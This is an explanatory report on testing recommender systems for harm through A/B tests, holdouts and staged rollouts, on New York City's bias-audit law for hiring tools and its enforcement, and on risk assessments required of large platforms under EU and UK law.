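Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 during the trial, and the new ranking model would raise this by 20%. Then p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.00012, and the difference between them is 0.00002. The top line is 7.85 × 0.00022, or about 0.0017. Dividing by 0.00002² gives about 4.3 million users in each group. The numbers for other harms are:

| Users harmed under the old model | Users needed in each group to detect a 20% rise |
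|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 430,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 million |

The largest platforms could run all of these tests, at least on adults, but a service with 200,000 users could run only the first. *Evaluating recommender systems*, the study for Ofcom, notes that A/B tests require specialist staff and software that the smallest services probably can't afford, so those services may do better with surveys and with counts of what users see.

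By the same formula, a test would need about 270 million teenagers in each group to detect a 0.24% rise, Meta's limit, in a harm that affects 1 teenager in 100. Chapman and Steinberg's figures imply that Instagram has about 13 million teenage users in the United States. Meta must therefore either have applied the limit to something much easier to measure, such as the share of all views that go to bad content, or have accepted that its tests would often miss a breach.

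### Holdouts, surveys and splitting the results

A long-term holdout is a random group of users who get none of a series of changes. Comparing them with everyone else after a year measures the combined effect of all the releases, including slow effects and losses that were each small enough to pass when the changes were tested one at a time. Twitter kept a control group off the personalised timeline it introduced in 2016. Meßmer and Degeling explain that Twitter's researchers later used this group to find that the timeline amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. The researchers couldn't find out why, because a holdout doesn't identify which change caused an effect.

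Comparing users with a holdout group won't reveal effects that spread between users, because people in the group still read what everyone else writes. The people in the group also miss out on improvements. A platform could reasonably give them every safety fix and withhold only changes meant to raise engagement.

User surveys can measure things that don't show up in clicks. *Evaluating recommender systems* describes "experience sampling", in which a service asks people at random moments what they have just seen. A survey alone can't show why people answer as they do. But if the service asks both groups in an A/B test the same questions, it can attribute a difference in their answers to the change being tested as confidently as it could a difference in clicks. The main weakness is that the survey only covers people who reply. Someone who felt so bad that they deleted the app won't answer,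 so the platform should also count how many people leave.

A test can detect harm with far fewer people if its results are split by age and vulnerability. If all the victims of a 1-in-10,000 harm belong to an identifiable 1% of users, the rate among those users is 1 in 100, and the test needs only 43,000 of them in each group it compares. The platform has to know who they are, which may mean using what people watch to infer that they are depressed. That is intrusive, although the recommendation system may already be using the same information.

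The more ways a platform splits its results, the more false alarms it will get. Chance alone would have produced about 13 among X's personas. A platform can choose a few groups in advance, such as under-16s and people who have recently searched for self-harm, and run a second test before believing a surprising result in any other group.

### Releasing in stages

A platform can also give a change to a small share of users first and stop if something goes wrong. Kuaishou does a version of this, with a minimum waiting period before it expands a release and a halt if its monitoring detects instability. Suppose a service has a billion users, the old model harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and the platform compares each stage with everyone who doesn't yet have the change:

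| Users with the change | Cases expected under the old model | Cases if harm rises by 20% | Would the platform notice? | Cases if harm triples | Would the platform notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 12 | Rarely | 30 | Almost always |
| 1 million | 100 | 120 | About half the time | 300 | Almost always |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1,200 | Almost always | 3,000 | Almost always |

The first stage is enough to detect a large increase in harm, and the later stages can detect smaller ones. Starting with 10 million users would detect both, but if the system had tripled the rate of harm, the test would have hurt 2,000 extra people instead of 20.

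The platform should write down beforehand which results will make it stop the test. Otherwise a team that has worked on a change for months will find reasons to wait for more data. Checking the results repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. If the team checks ten times, at regular intervals, and stops whenever a difference is significant at the 5% level, it will halt about 19% of harmless changes. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. For a severe harm, the platform might prefer to accept the false alarms, because stopping a harmless change wastes only some time and money.

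Some events are serious enough that a single case justifies stopping the test, without any statistics. One example is a new version of an account recommender suggesting a child's account to someone the platform has already banned for grooming.

### Testing on people who haven't agreed

Platforms generally don't ask users before running an A/B test on them, whereas medical researchers have to ask patients before giving them a drug that might harm them. For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether their moods would change. Many people were angry when the results came out in 2014, because nobody had asked or told the participants.

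To detect a 20% rise in a harm, a trial with two equal groups has to let about 86 extra people come to harm, whether the harm is common or rare. (This figure is any group size in the first table of sample sizes multiplied by the increase in the rate.) None of the 86 agreed to this, and if the harm is self-injury, some of them may be children.

The main defence of testing a change on some users without their consent is that releasing it to everyone without a trial is usually worse. If a platform releases the change to a billion people and it harms 1 in 10,000 of them, 100,000 people will be harmed, also without their consent, and nobody will be measuring the harm. This is a good defence of testing a change that the company honestly expects to be harmless, but a poor one if scripted accounts have already shown that the change sends self-harm videos to depressed teenagers, because the company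 can then choose not to release it at all.

A platform can test whether dieting videos harm people by showing a random group fewer of them and checking whether that group feels better than the rest. This answers much the same question as showing people more of the videos, and nobody gets a worse feed than they would have had anyway.

A platform can ask for consent when a trial needs thousands of people instead of millions. It could recruit a paid panel, with parents' permission for the younger members, and survey them for months. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't. For example, an unhappy 14-year-old may not want to ask a parent to sign a form about what they watch.

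If a platform leaves teenagers out of trials, it avoids experimenting on them, but they then get changes tested only on adults. The platform could instead try a change on scripted teenage accounts, then on adults, and then on a small group of teenagers with a strict stopping rule. If it isn't willing to test on teenagers, it could leave them on the old version.

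## Have laws requiring bias audits of hiring tools worked?

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires an independent bias audit of certain screening tools before employers use them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The law has led some employers to publish figures they might otherwise have kept private. Nobody knows whether it has made hiring fairer, and the way the city wrote the law makes this hard to find out.

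### What an employer has to do

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains what employers must do. An employer must make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. It must publish a summary with the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on its careers page is enough.

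The notice has to explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but the employer doesn't have to offer everyone a human alternative. Wright and colleagues point out that applicants who distrust the tool can avoid it by not applying.

The employer is responsible for the audit even if it bought the tool from a vendor. A vendor may commission one audit and share it with its customers. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build the tool. Anyone who meets these conditions can do the audit, because DCWP doesn't approve auditors.

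An employer needs the first audit before using a tool, but DCWP wants auditors to work from records of the tool's use. The rules therefore let a new customer rely on other employers' records, even if those employers were hiring for different jobs. If there aren't enough records, the auditor can use "test data", which means anything other than real records of the tool's use. DCWP's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from. The rules are therefore loosest for a tool that nobody has used yet, when a pre-release test could do the most good.

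### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

The law doesn't require auditors to compare applicants by age, disability or pregnancy. Research by Groves and others, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying had influenced both this omission and the definition of the tools covered. The law probably wouldn't have applied to iTutorGroup's alleged age rule, since a fixed cutoff involves no machine learning or statistical modelling. Even if it had applied, the audit could have ignored age.

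Some tools are exempt because of what they do. DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* excludes the output of software that transcribes interviews, a step that the American Civil Liberties Union says disadvantages deaf applicants. Tools that search a résumé bank and invite people to apply are also exempt, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. If such a tool invites mostly men, an audit of the next stage could still find that men and women advance at equal rates.

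### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One weights its score at 40%, and experience and a written test at 30% each. The other weights the score at 30% and the other two criteria at 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the tool would give an applicant the same score at both. Applicants can't see the weights, and Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover it.

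Even a careful employer might struggle to tell whether a tool meets the law's definition. One comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* describes a candidate score that is 90% interview ratings and 10% machine learning. If the employer relies mostly on the combined score, it is unclear whether the small automated part brings the whole score under the law.

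The weight an employer officially gives a tool's recommendation may also differ from the weight recruiters give it in practice. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people mostly followed even severely biased recommendations. An employer whose recruiters did the same could still honestly describe the tool's recommendation as one factor among several.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

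The students couldn't tell how many employers had broken the law, because they couldn't see which ones it covered. If it covered only 20 of the 391, then 90% of the covered employers posted an audit, but if it covered 300, only 6% did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

The study lists seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use a hiring tool covered by the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have done the audit but kept the results private to avoid legal trouble. It may have sent the notice by email, which is allowed, or posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations.

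Legal risks also discourage employers from publishing their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a year of one violation could cost up to $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a bad ratio might help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues found no federal promise to protect employers who publish such figures. An employer that thinks the city is unlikely to check may reasonably conclude that it will lose less money by not publishing.

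Gerchick and colleagues report that the audits Wright's team found contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. This may mean that most tools treat groups fairly evenly. Or employers may have withheld audits with bad results, which would make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. DCWP keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The auditing firms Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI produced more than half of the reports.

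Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source of the rest. Some of the test data was useless. In at least one case, the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so with enough invented applicants every ratio will come out near 1, even if the real tool is as biased as Amazon's résumé scorer. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

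Audits that used real records also had problems. The researchers thought it likely that reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same underlying analyses. Sharing results can be legal, since the city lets auditors pool employers' data. But a JetBlue applicant who wanted to know how JetBlue used the tool often couldn't tell from such a report how many of the people in it had applied there.

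More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This may seem to contradict the 96% in the earlier study, but an audit contains many ratios. With two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations, there can be 23. If an audit reports 18 of them and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is 52%. (The real ratios aren't independent, and the two studies covered different sets of audits, so this is only a rough reconciliation.)

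All of the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a selection rate less than four-fifths that of a White group. In the others, the groups that did best and worst varied.

The bigger problem was missing data on applicants' race or sex. Applicants with missing data appeared in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known.

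For each audit that disclosed how many people were missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much those people could change the ratios. In the worst case, where all the missing people belong to whichever group is being checked, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing people belong to each group in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%. Both figures count ratios that could be below 0.8 given the published data, so they don't mean that 70% or 28% of the tools discriminate.

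DCWP forbids auditors to estimate people's race or sex when that information is missing. This avoids mistakes about individuals, but it leaves applicants who decline to answer out of the calculation. As a partial remedy, Gerchick and colleagues suggest publishing the selection rate for people whose race or sex is unknown. If that rate is close to everyone else's, the worst cases are much less likely.

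Some reports omitted information that employers must publish. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer started using the tool. Without that date, readers can't check whether the employer met the law's main requirement, which is to audit the tool before using it. The researchers also couldn't find which job was involved in 62% of the audits, although the law doesn't explicitly require employers to publish this.

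The researchers also found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, or the researchers may have missed the newer reports. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, and some companies had posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the earlier results.

Companies still advertised good results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed a tool on anything.

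### Two complaints in two years

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, given to the City Council in June 2025, the agency's head at the time said it had not received many complaints. She also said that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources for the job.

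A low number of complaints isn't reassuring if people don't know when to complain or can't get through. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, had staff call 311, the city's information line, to test whether complaints got through. About 75% of the test calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but its guidance doesn't say that the notice to applicants must name the tool, so applicants may not know what it's called.

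The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law.

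DCWP had found the 32 companies in publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so these employers had at least visibly tried to comply. The review did not cover employers that had posted nothing, where serious violations seem more likely.

One reason is that DCWP hadn't used the enforcement tools it had. DLA Piper writes that staff didn't follow the agency's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It is less clear whether the agency could have looked for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues understood the law to give it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. DCWP blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

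DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer review of audits, checks on whether employers repeat them each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations. But it declined to research why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it may still look into some of them. The promised changes should help people who already suspect a violation, but they will do little about employers that nobody reports.

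### What New York has changed since

The agency's leadership and budget have changed more than the law has. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and the agency has a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. One or two fines might influence employers more than the promised training.

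New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but it doesn't change the audits private employers need. Hoodline reports that a council bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI, educate the public and recommend enforcement. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. The page does tell visitors that they can report a missing audit, summary or notice.

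### What employers and auditors object to

According to one public comment on the draft rules, an audit based only on impact ratios "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". This is a serious criticism, because a ratio alone can't show whether a gap between groups comes from something the job requires. An employer that has properly validated its test may resent having to publish a number that makes it look prejudiced.

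But the objection is stronger against requiring a minimum ratio, which New York doesn't do, than against publishing ratios. DCWP lets auditors add explanations to the required figures, so an employer could publish evidence of validity alongside a low ratio. The objection also applies to high ratios, since the audit doesn't have to cover validity.

Employers are also responsible for software they can't inspect. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed. Auditors also worried that the law is vague enough for a dishonest company to choose whichever interpretation suits it.

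In January 2023, before the rules were final, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, urged DCWP to clarify what an audit had to include. Its letter is reproduced in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* (2023). Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors who have done this work say the audits aren't full evaluations of a hiring tool.

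DCI Consulting Group, which published Timko and Schmidt's article on its blog, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Auditors also depend on the companies they examine for business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege. The public would still see only the summary that the law requires.

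Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. People would then no longer have to search for audits, and companies couldn't quietly replace old results. Registration alone wouldn't solve the problem of null compliance, because an employer that considered its tool exempt would have no reason to register it. The city would also have to make employers list the tools they think are exempt and explain why.

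### How other laws divide the work

New York requires employers to test their hiring tools but sets no rules for what they do with the results. In Illinois, the Human Rights Act has since 1 January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Act doesn't require a bias audit, so an employer that never tests its tool may comply for years. But if the tool discriminates, the employer violates the Act even if it didn't know about the problem.

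California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, also do not require a bias test, but they give employers a reason to run one. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can count for or against the employer, as can the quality of the testing, how recent it was, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations cover age and disability as well as race and sex. They also require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which would make it easier to get the kind of evidence that Derek Mobley's lawyers have struggled to obtain.

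The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the burden on the company that builds the tool. It classes recruitment software, including software that targets job adverts, as high-risk. Before selling such a tool, the developer must test it, examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and prepare records that regulators can demand. The developer usually assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

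Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, required both developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most employers using such tools would have had to assess the tools' effects every year and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they discovered discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

The table compares the five designs. For the EU and Colorado, it shows the laws as first enacted, which may differ from the rules companies must follow now.

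| Law | Must a test come before use? | Who does it? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, and again every year | An independent auditor | The public sees a summary | Nothing under this law |
| Illinois | No | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | The employer is liable if its use of the tool discriminates |
| California | No | The employer or vendor, if it chooses | A court, if the test becomes evidence | The employer's response can help or hurt its defence |
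| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, before sale | The developer | Regulators, on request | The developer must fix or withdraw a tool that breaks the rules |
| Colorado (2024 version) | An assessment when the employer deploys the tool, then yearly | The employer or a contractor | The attorney general, on request | The employer must report discrimination it discovers |

Suppose a vendor finds before its first sale that its tool advances Black applicants at 70% of the rate for White applicants. Under the EU's rules, the vendor would have to investigate and deal with any unlawful bias before selling the tool. In California, it would have a strong incentive to do so, because a record showing that it knew about the gap and ignored it could hurt it in court. In New York, the vendor's first customer could commission a separate audit using test data, publish the resulting ratio, however low, and start screening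 applicants 10 business days after posting a notice.

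## What do legally required risk assessments of platforms show?

New York's law specifies which ratios employers must publish about a hiring tool. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess a much wider range of harms, but mostly lets them decide what to measure. The platforms' public reports describe many safety features but rarely give evidence that any of them work. Internal documents from US lawsuits show that Meta and TikTok had collected such evidence, and that hardly anyone used some of the features.

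### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design or use, including their algorithms. There are four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
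- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors, and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, as well as gender-based violence

A feed that shows a depressed teenager one sad video after another comes under the last of these, even if every video is legal.

A company must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before it releases any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changing the recommendation system or the default settings. Every year an outside auditor, chosen and paid by the company, checks whether it has complied.

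The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

Platforms carried out their first risk assessments in 2023 but didn't publish them until late 2024, and they can remove confidential information before publishing. People can use the published reports to judge how a company handled a risk, but the reports come too late to warn them before a release.

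The duty to assess new features comes closest to requiring pre-release testing of a feed. But the Act doesn't define a "critical impact", and the company is the first to judge whether a feature has one. Instagram launches more than 500 ranking models a year, and Meta could plausibly argue that almost none of them has a critical impact by itself. If each one made the feed slightly worse, only the yearly assessment could detect the combined effect.

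### TikTok Lite: a launch without an assessment

In April 2024, TikTok released the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. Rewarding people for watching videos could obviously encourage compulsive use, so the programme was a strong candidate for an assessment before launch.

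On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok replied that under-18s couldn't use them and that it had set a daily limit on rewards for watching videos. On 24 April it voluntarily suspended the programme. In August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the commitment. The Commission closed the case without fining TikTok or ruling that it had broken the law.

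The duty to assess risks worked quickly in this case, but only after people had started using the feature. Anyone could see what TikTok had launched and when, which helped. If TikTok had changed a ranking weight so that people watched for ten minutes longer, the Commission might never have known to ask for an assessment. The case didn't establish whether the rewards had harmed anyone, because TikTok withdrew them before there was much to measure.

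### What the companies reported, and what they had measured

Chapman and Steinberg, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compared the 2025 assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from the US lawsuits. Most of the numbers in the assessments are hard to interpret. According to Meta, Facebook removed 6.8 million posts and other items between January and March 2025 for breaking its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and had found 98.9% of them before anyone reported them.

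The percentage leaves out everything Facebook missed. If a platform removes 99 posts that its software found and one that a user reported, it can claim 99%, whether it left up ten other harmful posts or ten thousand. The 6.8 million is also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean either that Facebook had improved its detection or that people had posted more of this material.

TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. That is less than 3% of its users there, who number well over 100 million. The figure doesn't show whether the filters kept unwanted videos out of people's feeds.

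The internal documents contain the missing kind of number. Before Meta launched an optional reminder to take a break, it predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it. Only 0.4% turned it on. Chapman and Steinberg collected similar figures for other features:

| Feature | Who the figure covers | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's break reminder | Teenagers | 0.4% |
| Instagram's parental supervision | Young US users, March 2025 | 0.38% |
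| Facebook's parental supervision | Minors | 0.15% |
| Instagram's "Not Interested" button | Users, November 2023 to April 2024 | 0.029% |
| TikTok's break videos | Minors | 0.62% |
| TikTok's sleep reminders | Users, January 2024 to January 2025 | 0.7–1.8% |
| TikTok's daily time limit, on by default | Users, January 2024 to January 2025 | 77–91% |

A feature that so few people use can't do much about a widespread problem. If the 0.4% of teenagers who use Meta's reminder each cut their use by an hour a day, the average for all teenagers would fall by about 14 seconds. The reminder might still be worth having if those teenagers were the ones who most needed it, but Meta would have to find out who they were.

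People may be unhappy with how long they spend on the apps even if few use the tools for limiting that time. Between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the expert report, told TikTok they wanted more tools to manage their time. Only 37% knew such tools existed. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

The last row of the table suggests turning features on by default, but a high percentage there doesn't prove that a feature works, because people can dismiss a reminder and carry on. An undated TikTok study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of its break videos. In the A/B tests described earlier, TikTok's screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays.

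The companies had also measured risks that their assessments barely discussed. According to an internal Instagram presentation, 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification. Meta's EU assessments don't examine whether notifications keep people on its apps for longer. This omission matters because Meta could turn off night-time notifications for teenagers without changing the ranking.

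The comparison has weaknesses. Many of the documents are undated, most concern US users, and some describe the apps before the companies added newer protections. The documents also come mainly from plaintiffs, whom Meta accuses of quoting selectively. European teenagers may use these features more than American ones do, but their use would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

Regulators also have information that isn't in the public reports. The Commission can demand internal data and has done so in its investigations of both companies.

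### What the Commission has done about weak assessments

Most of the Commission's cases are still at the stage of "preliminary findings", which resemble formal charges. The company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. These are the main cases of 2026 in which the Commission criticised a company's assessment:

| Date | Company | What the Commission says the assessment lacked | Stage |
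|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Proper analysis of harm from "addictive" features | Preliminary |
| 29 April | Meta | Proper use of outside evidence about under-13s on its apps | Preliminary |
| 28 May | Temu | Specific evidence about its own service | Final, with a €200 million fine |
| 10 July | Meta | Proper analysis of harm from "addictive" features | Preliminary |
| 6 November | TikTok | Proper analysis of "rabbit holes" | Preliminary |
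| 3 December | Meta | Proper analysis of scam adverts | Preliminary |

The February case concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. One complaint in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) is that TikTok disregarded how much time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok had studied a closely related measure, the share of teenage users active between midnight and 5 a.m. Documents from the US lawsuits put it at 19% of those aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17.

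The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendation system. Stokel-Walker reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In the July case, the European Commission makes much the same complaints about Meta. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), teenagers can easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta turns on by default. The Commission suggests that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

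Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for that case contestable. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so the Commission has to argue that these features endanger people's wellbeing and that Meta's safeguards are inadequate. But the Commission has an easier task than the plaintiffs in the American trials, who had to persuade a jury that a platform had harmed a particular person. This is because the Act covers foreseeable as well as actual harm, and a company can break it by failing to investigate a risk properly.

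The November case is the most relevant to ranking. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok had identified some of the risk itself in its 2025 assessment, where it accepted that watching many similar videos can be bad for people even when each video is within the rules.

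Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* why the rest of that assessment is hard to check. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that includes repeated videos, long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Its main safeguard against repetition is software that spaces out similar videos, but TikTok doesn't reveal how much repetition the software allows.

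TikTok supported the lower rating by citing the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number doesn't measure how well its software spaces out similar videos, because the software works on videos that don't break the rules. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a teenager 50 permitted videos about loneliness in a row.

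Temu is an online marketplace, but its case is relevant to feeds because it led to the first fine under the Digital Services Act for an inadequate risk assessment. The Act's first fine of any kind, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules and for a misleading verification badge. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) adds that Temu hadn't properly examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products.

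Even this case was slow, given that a platform can change its ranking hundreds of times in two years. The Commission opened it in October 2024, and Temu had until 28 August 2026 to propose a remedy. Approval could then take about two more months, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision in either addictive-design case. The November finding was its fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complained in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the company had so far escaped far-reaching consequences. Meta made binding commitments on 3 December, but they concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make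 it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

### How the UK's duty differs

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers many more services, including small ones. They must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content that harms children. Before making "any significant change" to its design or operation, a service must assess that change's effects. This seems a lower threshold than the EU's "critical impact", so it should cover more changes to recommendation systems, but companies still have to decide which changes are significant.

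Ofcom, the regulator, also links the duty to A/B tests. Its code of practice on illegal content recommends that some higher-risk services collect safety data when they test changes to their recommendation systems on users, so that they can tell whether a change would show people more illegal content. This adds little work, since these services already run the tests, but Ofcom doesn't expect services that don't test their changes to start.

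Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom's fines in 2025 were far smaller and didn't concern ranking. In October it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including one for its risk assessment. In December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks.

In January 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people, Ofcom opened an investigation into X. It covers, among other things, whether the company updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Two weeks later, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed Grok before releasing it in the EU. It also extended an existing investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. Opening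 these investigations doesn't establish that X broke UK or EU law, but both regulators were asking what the company had checked before release.

Most services don't have to publish their UK risk assessments. Ofcom can demand them, but outsiders have even less to examine than in the EU.

### Are the reports improving?

Supporters of the EU's system can reasonably say that it is new. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* describes the first yearly overview by the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. Later editions are expected to include more evidence on which safeguards work, partly because researchers can now apply for access to platforms' internal data.

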